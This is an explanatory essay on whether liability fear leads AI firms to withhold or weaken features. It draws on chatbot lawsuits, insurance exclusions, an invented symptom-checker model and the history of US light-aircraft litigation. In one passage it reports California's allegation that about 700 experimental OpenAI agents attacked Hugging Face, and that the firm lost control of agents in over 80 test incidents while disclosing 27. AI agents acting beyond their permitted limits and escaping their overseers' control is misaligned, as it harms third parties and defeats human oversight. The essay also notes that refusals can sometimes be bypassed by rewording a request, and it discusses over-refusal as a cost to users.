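# Liability fear as a reason AI firms withhold or weaken capabilities

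## What counts as a weakened AI feature, and what can its maker be sued for?

Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, uses a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to describe users' photos. In September 2023 the app's makers told users, in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), that OpenAI's software might blur faces in a picture or leave them out of the description because of "legitimate privacy considerations".

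A capability is anything a model can do when someone makes a full effort to get it to, whether or not a product offers it. A withheld capability is one the firm does not offer to some or all users. A degraded feature is one the firm offers but deliberately weakens with refusals, filters or vague answers that the technology does not require. For example, Be My Eyes had a degraded feature that still described the room to users but did not always describe the people in it.

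Fear of lawsuits may be one of many reasons firms withhold or weaken AI features. Economists and lawyers call it over-deterrence, or a chilling effect, when liability stops activity whose benefits exceed its harms. The opposite problem is under-deterrence, when liability is too light to stop activity that does more harm than good. How much a firm has to fear depends on its legal exposure, which is the expected cost of lawsuits and government enforcement, including legal fees in cases it wins.

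### How a firm weakens a feature

The bluntest method is to release nothing. Outsiders then cannot use the capability and may not know that it exists.

A refusal comes from the model itself, which the firm has trained to decline certain requests or instructed to decline them in hidden text placed before the user's question. The model usually still contains the underlying information, so people can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request. A filter is a separate program that blocks some of what goes into the model or comes out of it. The filter is part of the product, so the same model may answer without it elsewhere, such as through the interface that AI firms sell to software developers.

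Firms also limit features to certain users, such as paying customers, vetted security researchers or adults. In 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI limited open-ended chat to adults.

Some restrictions exist only in the terms of use, like OpenAI's rule against tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. This kind of rule may not change the model's answers, but it lets the firm argue in court that the user broke the agreement or should not have relied on an answer. News that a chatbot "no longer gives" some kind of advice is therefore worth testing on the chatbot itself.

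### What the law asks

Most private suits against AI firms rest on tort law, which lets people sue over harms other than breach of contract. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, and judges have developed much of it case by case, so a claim that succeeds in one state can fail in another.

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person suing, has to show that the firm owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to show the second of these, because a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The plaintiff still has to show that the product was defective. The defect can be in a single copy, such as a cracked bottle, but the AI suits mostly allege a design defect, where every copy came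 out as the maker intended and the plaintiff objects to the design itself.

A product can be dangerous without being defective, as kitchen knives are, so courts need a way to identify bad designs. In many states, the plaintiff must point to a safer alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the risk without spoiling the product. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. A design can be defective there simply because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It can also be defective because its risks outweigh its benefits, and the maker must prove otherwise once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury.

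Design-defect law leads most directly to a degraded feature when the safer design is a weaker one, as will often be the case for chatbots. In a group of suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the features that allegedly made ChatGPT dangerous. They include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, increased sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) and availability at any hour. OpenAI could scale back all of these, but some users would miss them.

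The test is still hard to apply to AI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular line of programming, and cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how little developers know about why a model chooses its words. It is therefore hard to say which change to the model would have prevented a given conversation. Plaintiffs have an easier time with the parts people wrote by hand, such as age checks and alerts to parents.

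Even if a product's design is sound, its maker can also be liable for failure to warn, depending on what the firm knew. In April 2026 OpenAI asked Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, to halt a suit over a murder-suicide because a similar case was already under way in state court. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Seeborg refused, reasoning that what OpenAI knew about the risk of users harming others might differ from what it knew about the risk of users harming themselves.

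The maker's knowledge also matters for punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. They typically require something like conscious disregard for other people's safety. The classic evidence is an internal memo that described the danger before launch.

Plaintiffs obtain such memos through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The lawyers in the San Francisco cases told the court to expect terabytes of data. Courts can also order disclosure quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an alleged stalker's use of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that a judge gave the company until 17 April, eight days after she filed, to turn over the man's chat logs to her lawyers. Even if a firm wins at trial, discovery can cost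 it money and embarrass it.

### Product or service?

Strict liability applies to products. People who sell a service, such as accountants, are normally liable only for negligence. AI firms would therefore much prefer to be treated as selling a service.

The best-known ruling on this point came from a federal court in Florida on 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy had died by suicide after long involvement with invented characters on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued the company and Google. *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product so long as the alleged defect lay in its design and not in the ideas or expressions within it. The mother had complained that the characters used human mannerisms, and that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent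 content or report problems. The court reasoned that although conversations may have done the harm, the app's design made them possible. It also let the claims against Google proceed, on the theory that Google had supplied a component, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech under the First Amendment.

The ruling is well known but has limited legal weight. The court was deciding the company's motion to dismiss, so it assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true and considered only whether they would amount to a legal claim. A trial court's ruling does not bind other trial courts, and in July 2025 the court denied a request to certify an early appeal.

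The law professor Eric Goldman criticized the reasoning in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argued that product liability is meant for physical goods, and that an app's design can't be separated from its content because nobody can discuss the defect without discussing what the app does. The second objection seems to me too broad to cover an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters talk about.

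 It has more force against the charge of sycophancy, which shows up only in words.

Goldman also feared that if the component theory makes any firm that licenses out its model potentially liable for what customers build with it, model makers might stop licensing and offer only their own products. The lawyer Lena Kempe, in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), recommends the milder response of writing contracts that ban high-risk uses such as mental health and require customers to cover the supplier's losses if someone sues.

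Other courts disagree about whether online platforms are products or services. In 2023, a California decision found Facebook closer to a service, while a federal decision examined social media platforms function by function, according to National Law Review. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that US courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while the norms of reasonable AI safety are still forming.

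If Calo is right, a firm can protect itself fairly well by testing carefully and keeping the feature. Under strict liability, careful testing protects the firm less and changing the feature protects it more. The two rules differ less in practice than on paper, though, because weighing a design's risks against its benefits looks a lot like asking whether a reasonable firm would have chosen it.

The European Union's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product even when the maker supplies it as an online service. It applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the firm was careless. A court may presume a defect if the firm fails to disclose evidence as ordered, and may ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes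 it excessively difficult to meet. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage. However, the directive does not treat mere information as a product, so a chatbot maker may still make an argument close to the one in Florida, that a harmful answer was information and not a fault in the software.

### The suits against OpenAI

Private plaintiffs sued first. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025 for strict liability and negligence, over both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings. On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate twelve such cases, so one judge hears them all, though each remains a separate suit. OpenAI supported the request, and Adam Raine's father opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco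 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product.

Other suits rest on different legal theories. In one, a plaintiff in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

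State governments followed, mostly suing under consumer-protection statutes, which let an attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, sue over deceptive business practices. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds, especially when addressing parents. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many rival products lack (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

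A firm that could be sued for deception can make its product safer, which may mean weakening it, or promise less about it, which costs much less and leaves the product unchanged.

California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI concerns autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, rather than a chatbot. It centres on a July attack by about 700 of the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law, so the total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations.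 The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27.

The agents in the July attack were running experimental models under evaluation. Withholding a capability from customers would not have addressed this complaint, because the alleged wrong is in how OpenAI developed and tested its models. This kind of legal risk gives a firm a reason to contain its experiments better, but little reason to weaken its products.

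### Other reasons to hold back

A firm that drops a feature while all these cases are pending may be afraid of being sued, or it may have another reason. The obvious alternative is fear of misuse. A company can withhold help with hacking because it wants to prevent hacking, regardless of who might sue. A restriction made for that reason should depend on the level of danger and loosen for vetted specialists. Restrictions caused by regulation tend to vary by region, since a feature that only European rules forbid will usually be unavailable only in Europe. Cost is easier to identify as the reason, because an expensive feature often returns at a higher price.

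Concern for reputation is the hardest motive to separate from fear of liability. A death that leads to a lawsuit also leads to headlines, so a company that changes its product the following week could be responding to either. Better evidence would come from a firm that altered a feature when the law changed while the danger, the cost and the publicity stayed much the same. The blurred faces are weaker evidence because the reasons given for them were mixed. Be My Eyes mentioned privacy and a patchwork of laws, while The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* also pointed to misuse and to complaints from people whose gender or mood the model got wrong.

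## When does it pay a firm to weaken a useful feature?

Suppose an AI firm cares only about money, and that reputation, regulators and misuse play no part in its decisions. Its choice between a full feature and a degraded one then depends on a short sum:

profit = revenue − (harms caused × cost per harm × share of harms that lead to payment)

The share matters because many injured people never sue, and some who sue lose. Legal fees and punitive damages would raise the cost per harm. The sum leaves out running costs, assuming they are about the same for both versions.

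For users, the net benefit of a feature that catches dangerous illnesses early is (harms averted − harms caused) × cost per harm. The firm pays for the harms it causes but earns nothing directly for those it averts, so harms averted don't appear in its sum. Someone whose stroke an app caught in time does not send the maker a share of what they saved. Tort law also rarely makes a company pay for help it never offered, so a firm that withholds the app usually owes nothing to a patient the app would have saved.

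### An invented example

The figures here are fictional. A symptom checker handles 10 million consultations a year. Its maker can ship the full version or a weakened one that answers vaguely and tells most people to see a doctor. Each harm, caused or averted, is valued at $300,000.

| | Full version | Degraded version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5m | $4m |
| Harms caused | 100 | 10 |
| Harms averted | 1,000 | 200 |
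| Net benefit to users | $270m | $57m |
| Profit if the firm pays for every harm | −$25m | $1m |
| Profit if it pays for 1% of harms | $4.7m | $3.97m |

If the firm has to pay for every harm, it releases the degraded version. This leaves the firm $26 million better off than releasing the full version would, but leaves users $213 million worse off. The degraded version spares 90 people an injury but fails to protect 800 others, who have no claim against anyone.

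The full version brings in $1 million more than the weakened one and does $27 million more harm. It is therefore more profitable only if the firm pays for fewer than 1 in 27 harms, or about 3.7%. The full version still makes money until that share reaches 1 in 6, so between those two points the firm has a financial reason to weaken a feature it could have kept at a profit.

Now suppose the app is persuasive but medically useless, so it averts no harm. The firm's calculation does not change, because it never included averted harms. If the firm pays for 1% of harms, it still ships the full version, which now does $30 million of damage with no benefit to offset it. The share must be below 3.7% for the firm to ship the full version of the useful app, but above 3.7% to stop it from shipping the useless one, so no single share gives the right result for both.

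### Could a higher price save the full version?

The firm could charge for the protection it provides. For the full version to be more profitable than the degraded one while the firm pays for every harm, it would have to bring in $31 million, or $3.10 a consultation instead of 50 cents. That is far less than the $30 of harm the average consultation averts, and the firm would also compensate anyone it injured. This assumes that nobody leaves when the price goes up.

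Economists have long used this reasoning to question how much product liability adds. *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, a formal model, starts from the point that sophisticated, forward-looking buyers would pay more for products that malfunction less often. There are several reasons to doubt that the prices of AI products will adjust in this way.

Many chatbots are free, and advertising revenue does not rise when an answer prevents a stroke. A flat monthly subscription is not much better, because a user whose life the app saved pays the same as one who found it useless. A competitor with few assets would also have little to lose in court, so it could keep offering the full version at 50 cents.

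Users may also misjudge the product. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, give the example of Joe, whose airline won't refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost him $500, and an AI legal tool costs $10. The tool can be worth buying even if its advice is sometimes bad, as long as the most he can lose by following it is his claim. But courts have penalized people for citing cases that AI made up. If Joe doesn't know this, he may pay for a tool that on average leaves him worse off. When buyers can't tell how accurate a tool is, the maker of a more accurate one has trouble charging more for it.

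Finally, some of the people at risk are not customers. Someone whose stalker uses a chatbot has no say in what the stalker pays for it, just as a pedestrian has no say in what a driver pays for a car.

### Liability and the date of launch

A firm can also delay its launch. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, modeled that decision for self-driving cars. In their model, one company owns the technology and competes with ordinary cars. It continually decides how much to spend on safety and, after launch, what to charge. The spending builds a stock of safety knowledge, which shrinks by 7% a year unless the firm renews it. As the stock grows, the accident rate falls, quickly at first and then more slowly.

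When one of the cars crashes, the firm pays a fixed fraction of the damage, whether or not it was careless. This fraction, β, does the same job as the share of harms paid for in the symptom-checker example. The liability that the firm expects on each car is

accident rate × β × damage per accident ÷ (interest rate + rate at which cars wear out)

Dawid and Muehlheusser fitted the model to the 2017 US car market, with 7.4 accidents a year per 100 ordinary cars and about $39,000 of damage in each accident. If a self-driving car were exactly as safe as an ordinary one, a β of 29% would add roughly $8,900 to its production cost of about $34,800.

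Above that 29% cutoff, the firm in the model never develops the car. Below it, more liability makes the cars safer in the long run but delays the launch and slows early work on safety. This is because a safety improvement saves the firm liability costs on every car it sells, so a firm that expects few sales for years has little to save. For about the first eight years, safety knowledge was highest when the firm had no extra liability. Under the strictest rule that would still let the firm launch, safety knowledge took 20 years to pull ahead.

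The firm spent money on safety even with β at zero, because buyers bear part of the cost of a crash and will pay less for a dangerous car. This gives a carmaker some incentive to invest in safety that the maker of a free chatbot may lack. Dawid and Muehlheusser conclude that, under a rule that holds makers liable whether or not they were careless, makers of self-driving cars should bear no more liability than makers of ordinary cars.

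A negligence rule did better still. Under this rule, the firm pays for all the damage if its cars fall short of a set safety level and for none if they reach it, so it hurries to reach that level. The best level in the calibration was surprisingly lenient, at about 8.5 accidents a year per 100 cars, slightly worse than ordinary cars. This is partly because the keenest buyers value a self-driving car for reasons other than safety.

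The 29% figure should not be applied to chatbots, or taken very literally for cars. Dawid and Muehlheusser chose a cost of safety research that would produce a cutoff. In their model, if research is cheap enough, the firm launches whatever share of the damage it has to pay, and if research is expensive enough, it never launches. Their firm also has no rivals and cannot sell a deliberately weakened car. The pattern over time is more likely to apply to AI firms. It may even be stronger for them, because they learn a good deal about their products' faults from watching people use them, so if they launch late they lose knowledge as well as sales.

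### What makes firms too cautious

The negligence rule works well in that model because the firm knows exactly how safe its cars have to be. AI firms don't know what safety standard they have to meet, since courts still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product.

Even a small doubt about how a court would rule can lead the firm to weaken the symptom checker. Suppose any court would accept the degraded version as careful. A court might also accept the full version, but if it doesn't, the firm pays for all 100 harms. Shipping the full version then means risking $30 million to earn an extra $1 million, so the firm will weaken the app if the chance of losing exceeds 1 in 30. Few lawyers could promise a 97% chance of winning on such an unsettled question. New technology may be at a further disadvantage, since Dawid and Muehlheusser cite an argument by the economist W. Kip Viscusi that judges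 and juries tend to be tougher on defendants when the risk is novel.

Courts often judge whether a firm was careful by looking at what others in its industry do. *Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues that this reliance on custom in effect taxes innovators and subsidizes those who copy existing methods. In its example, a doctor named Jane invents a way to stabilize the heads of people hurt in car accidents. Her method injures 2% of patients, compared with 5% for the customary method. Yet doctors who use the customary method may win every suit against them, while those who use Jane's may have to compensate everyone it injures, so a doctor could owe more in damages for using the safer method.

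Rules of evidence also put defendants who use new methods at a disadvantage. When an unusual accident happens with something under the defendant's sole control, a court may let the jury infer carelessness without proof of a particular mistake. Following the usual precautions, unlike using a new method, protects a defendant from that inference. Many state courts also exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, which hurts a defendant whose method is too new for a consensus to have formed.

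Parchomovsky and Stein also predict something close to a withheld capability. Because sales create tort liability but research and patents do not, they expect inventors to finish and even patent inventions that they never sell, where research is fairly cheap. They expect other inventors to stick to small improvements on customary technology. They accept that plenty of innovation happens anyway, especially when the improvement is large. They propose that courts either stop relying on custom and weigh costs against benefits directly, or give innovations the same legal standing as custom.

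Their example probably overstates the effect outside medicine. Jane is a doctor, and the law holds doctors to customary care more strictly than it holds most businesses to the customs of their trade. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, cites Hand's statement that custom is "never" the measure of negligence. In practice, courts usually treat an industry's standards as evidence, and whether a firm followed them rarely decides a case by itself.

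Even if custom is only evidence, it could affect how firms design chatbots. Amir and colleagues expect makers of AI legal tools to avoid the most useful designs for fear of departing from accepted practice. AI firms are also still creating their customs. If the leading chatbots all decline to interpret blood tests, the first to interpret one will look reckless when it makes a mistake, and copying the others' refusals is an easy way for a firm to protect itself. If they all interpret blood tests, custom protects the firms whose chatbots answer.

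A long liability tail, meaning the risk of being sued over products sold long ago, adds to the harms a firm may have to pay for without adding revenue. When insurance costs soared for US makers of light aircraft in the 1980s, they were still liable for planes they had sold decades earlier. Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI firm can switch off an old product, unless it has let people download the model. But it can't take back advice the model has already given. If a symptom checker wrongly dismisses a lump, the patient may not sue for years, and by then the jury will be used to much better software.

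### When insurers pull out

Insurance normally makes these risks easier to bear by replacing a small chance of a huge bill with a regular premium. For years, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded those losses. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, when insurers had to pay for hacks they had never priced into their premiums.

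Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. In 2025 W.R. Berkley introduced what it called an absolute AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Most US general liability insurers build their policies on Verisk's standard forms, and in January 2026 Verisk offered them an optional clause that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Verisk also offered two narrower versions, one for harm from products and completed work.

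AI mistakes are hard to insure because they come in batches. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which can pass an entire faulty run and cause thousands of identical claims instead of one. An insurer can cover a thousand possible accidents if they are unrelated, because only a few will happen in any one year, but not if a single flaw would cause them all. Insurers also have few past losses to use in setting a price.

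It is unclear how widely insurers use the exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use one by April 2026, and cites a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. But a filing lets an insurer use a clause without showing how many customers' policies contain it. In July Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the clauses, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected some insurers to cover AI for a higher premium instead. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are already writing AI cover explicitly into their policies. In the United States, customers who lose cover may struggle to replace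 it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no substitute among products from state-licensed insurers.

Most of these exclusions apply to businesses that use AI as well as the firms that build it. A clinic that licenses the symptom checker and then loses its insurance cover may ask the maker for a more cautious version, or for a promise to pay any claims.

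The largest AI firms have trouble buying enough insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) carried a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. One source put the figure much lower, and all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the insurance industry lacked "enough capacity" for model makers. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, according to EconoFact. That settlement was over pirated books, so weakening a medical feature would not have prevented it. Still, a firm that pays claims with its own money has more reason to drop anything that might lead to another claim.

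### What makes firms too careless

An uninsured firm is cautious only if it has assets to lose. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might order. Amir and colleagues, drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, explain that such a firm ignores any liability beyond its assets. They consider this a serious problem in AI legal services, where small start-ups can cheaply advise thousands of people.

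Suppose the symptom checker's maker has $1 million left when the claims arrive, having already paid its revenue out to its owners. It loses the same $1 million whether it owes $3 million for the degraded version or $30 million for the full one. The full version earns more, so the firm ships it, even if it averts no harm. The law deliberately permits part of this. Henderson (2016), in *Torts v. Technology*, counts the limited liability of shareholders, who can lose only what they invested, among the rules that encourage innovative risk-taking.

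Firms also take too little care when victims can't trace their injuries to a cause. AI models are opaque, and Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* points out that one company's product may also depend on several others. A patient who followed a symptom checker's bad advice has to show what the app got wrong and that better advice would have changed the outcome. Proving this takes expert witnesses, who may cost more than the claim is worth. Amir and colleagues add that people often use AI legal tools because they can't afford a lawyer, which leaves them badly placed to sue when the tool fails.

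Disclaimers can reduce the share of harms a firm pays for, even when the cause is clear. Makers of AI legal tools commonly describe their products as "legal information" or "self-help" and have users accept broad waivers. *Product safety, contracts, and liability* identifies conditions in which a firm disclaims liability and spends too little on safety even when its buyers are well informed and might be expected to insist on better terms or a lower price. The likely reason is that a seller sets its terms to win over undecided customers. If those customers use the product lightly and seldom get hurt, a low price will persuade them more than a promise of compensation, and heavy users get the same contract. However, a disclaimer works only if courts enforce it, and it doesn't bind third parties, who never agreed to it.

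The same firm can be too cautious about one feature and too careless about another, because some harms are more likely than others to lead to payment. A wrong answer about a drug dose leaves a dated transcript and an injured user, so a fairly high share of such harms may lead to payment. The share will be close to zero when a feature makes the decisions of millions of people slightly worse.

It is also low for the very largest accidents, because even a rich company can't pay for a big enough loss. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers have the capacity or expertise to cover (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI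 Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). A court could make an AI company pay the full cost of a mistaken drug dose, but only a small part of the cost of a disaster on that scale.

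## What did lawsuits do to US light aircraft manufacturing?

AI firms seldom cite lawsuits as their reason for holding something back, but American makers of light aircraft cited them constantly in the 1980s and early 1990s. Congress changed the law to help these manufacturers in 1994, so their industry can be compared before and after, although much else changed over the same years.

US light aircraft manufacturers build for general aviation, which is civil flying outside the scheduled airlines. It includes private flying, flight training, crop dusting, air ambulance flights and business jet travel. About 70% of general aviation aircraft are small and have a single piston engine.

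### From 17,811 aircraft a year to 928

The industry counted 17,811 new aircraft in 1978, according to the magazine Aviation Safety. Of these, 14,398 had one piston engine, 2,634 had more than one, and fewer than 800 were turboprops or jets. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005), a law student's article that favors the 1994 reform, reports that annual sales of all types had fallen to 928 by that year.

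US production of piston aircraft appears to have fallen by 97%, from about 17,000 to 555 in 1993. Kister, in *General Aviation Revitalization Act*, gives the 555 as the output of the whole industry. It almost certainly covers all piston aircraft and no others, since sales of all types still came to 928 a year later. Writers on the collapse often start from about 14,000 instead of 17,000, which leaves out aircraft with more than one engine.

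Cessna, which had built at least half of the industry's aircraft, stopped making piston models in 1986 but kept making business jets. Piper's sales in 1990 were less than 2% of their level in the 1970s, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Russ Meyer, who ran Cessna, said exposure to lawsuits was the "sole reason" it had closed its single-engine lines.

### Suits over aircraft built decades earlier

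A well-maintained light aircraft can fly for half a century. When Helland and Tabarrok studied the industry in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), the average light aircraft in the US fleet was over 24 years old, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still in use. Cessna, Beech and Piper had all started building aircraft by 1932, and before 1994 they could be sued over a crash in any plane they had ever made. According to Kister, Piper had potential liability for 135,000 active aircraft by 1980.

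Kister puts the three leading makers' spending on claims, legal defense and related expenses at $24 million in 1976 and more than $210 million in 1986. Rodriguez gives similar amounts for 1978 and 1992, so the size of the increase is clearer than its timing. Insurers began to leave the market in 1985. Two years later Piper had no outside liability insurance, and Cessna and Beech each had to bear the first $50 million or $100 million of a year's losses. (Accounts differ on which firm had which figure.)

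Lawsuits were expensive even when manufacturers won. Beech reviewed 203 crashes from a four-year period, all of which federal agencies had investigated, and reported that none resulted from a defect in design or manufacture. People sued anyway, and Beech won most of the suits, but it spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim and over $100 million in total. The study was Beech's own, and the company had sometimes been at fault. The tails of its early V-tail Bonanzas tended to fail, usually fatally, and Beech took more than 25 years to acknowledge the defect.

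Rodriguez repeats a 1991 estimate that litigation added $70,000 to $100,000 to the cost of a new aircraft. That is plausible, because the 1986 liability bill of $210 million comes to $84,000 per aircraft if spread over the roughly 2,500 the industry delivered in 1985. The delivery figure is from AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), which collects the recollections of people who campaigned for the 1994 law. Spread over the 17,811 aircraft of 1978, the same bill would have been less than $12,000 each, so the cost per new aircraft was so high partly because sales had already collapsed.

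Cessna still faced lawsuits over its old aircraft after it stopped building new ones. Over the next eight years it spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits, at least one of them about a 47-year-old plane. Stopping production prevented only the liability that additional aircraft would have brought. It also meant Cessna no longer had to recover its legal costs by raising the price of new aircraft, which would have been difficult because buyers could choose used planes instead.

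### What makers took out of their products

The closest thing in this industry to a degraded AI feature is a pilot's manual with useful advice missing. Pilots without an instrument rating, the qualification to fly without seeing the ground or horizon, are supposed to stay out of clouds, but some enter one by accident. Several makers' manuals explained how to keep control of the aircraft if that happened. In *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment*, a chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, the engineer Bruce Peterman (1994) recounts that lawyers argued this advice could lead unqualified pilots to fly in dangerous weather. They made the same argument about instructions for taking off from and landing on soft fields. At least one manufacturer removed this kind of information.

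As with the symptom checker, the aircraft maker risked having to pay for a crash that the page helped cause, but earned nothing when the page saved a pilot.

Manufacturers also added warnings to their manuals about every use or hazard they could think of, because courts could hold them liable for failing to warn. Eventually there were so many warnings that they lost their effect.

Improving a design could itself lead to a claim. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aircraft, once recommended a standard position for the controls that work the landing gear and wing flaps. One company moved its controls to match at the next design change, and then faced a claim that the new position had "confused the pilot". In another case, someone refitted a plane's ailerons, the wing surfaces that make it roll, the wrong way round after maintenance. This was possible only by bending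 the hinge brackets, but the plaintiffs still alleged that the design should have prevented it.

Peterman gives figures for one unnamed company's line of engines. From 1982 to 1992, the company's spending on outside litigation and losses averaged 51% of what it spent on engineering for that line, including design, development and certification. The yearly figure ranged from 23% to 116%, so in at least one year litigation and losses cost more than engineering. The money did not necessarily come out of the engineering budget, and one product line may not represent the industry.

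Lawsuits also took up engineers' time, in some cases 20% of the staff's hours. If a connecting rod had failed for lack of oil, the plaintiff's lawyers would typically ask for every letter, test and service report about any connecting rod or lubrication system. Engineers had to explain notes that colleagues had written years earlier, when nobody expected a hostile lawyer to read them. They edited new documents with a future trial in mind. Some companies strictly enforced a policy of destroying records that had no clear business value and that the law did not require them to keep. If an engineer later wanted to revisit a discarded idea, the data might be gone, and the cost of producing it again could be enough to stop the work.

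Lawsuits also harmed joint research with universities. University staff who had worked with a manufacturer sometimes became expert witnesses against it and used what they had learned on the project. Manufacturers then hesitated to begin new projects with outsiders.

Peterman spoke for the industry and wrote in the year Congress was deciding whether to protect it. He doesn't name the companies or manuals, and he doesn't link any crash to a missing page. He concedes that litigation made firms pay more attention to how parts fail and how well a cabin protects people in a crash, and that engineers who had testified became better engineers. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that lawsuits contributed little or nothing to safety. FLYING's *Manufacturer Mandates* also describes makers who respond to the threat of suits by prescribing training and maintenance. Peterman's account is more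 convincing on what happened inside the firms, because destroying records makes a company look bad and an industry advocate had little reason to invent it.

Unison Industries made magnetos, an ignition technology as old as powered flight. Before 1985 it was developing an electronic replacement that would have improved engine performance and cut maintenance costs, but it decided not to sell it. An executive later told Congress that the company feared "becoming a technological pioneer" and thought a better ignition would make its existing products look unsound. Unison could wait because it also supplied jets and military programs. After the 1994 law, it spent $3 million on development and $400,000 on equipment to bring an electronic system to market, and said it would not have done so without the law.

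Unison, which gave that testimony, had benefited from the law. Still, it said what it had withheld and why, and it reversed the decision when the legal risk fell.

### The General Aviation Revitalization Act

President Clinton signed the General Aviation Revitalization Act on 17 August 1994. It created a statute of repose, a law that bars suits once a product reaches a fixed age, which for light aircraft is 18 years. Supporters of a cutoff argued that a design fault would normally appear within that time, especially because the FAA approves every design and requires regular inspections. They had earlier proposed 12 and then 15 years, but Senator Howard Metzenbaum wanted 18, which he reportedly described as a concession from having no limit at all.

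AVweb's *GARA* reproduces the statute, which covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying a scheduled passenger service when they crashed. The 18 years begin when the manufacturer delivers the aircraft to its first buyer or to a dealer. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period, so the maker of a new fuel pump in an old plane can still be sued. The Act overrides state laws that would allow a later suit.

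There are four exceptions:

- The manufacturer knowingly misled the FAA, or withheld required information from it, about something that contributed to the harm.
- The injured person was a passenger on the way to treatment for a medical or other emergency.
- The injured person was not aboard the aircraft.
- The claim rests on a written warranty.

Under the first exception, a California appeals court allowed a suit to proceed over a 1998 crash that killed four people, although the Bell helicopter involved was 22 years old. Bell had not told the FAA about at least five military crashes involving the same part when it asked to extend the maintenance interval.

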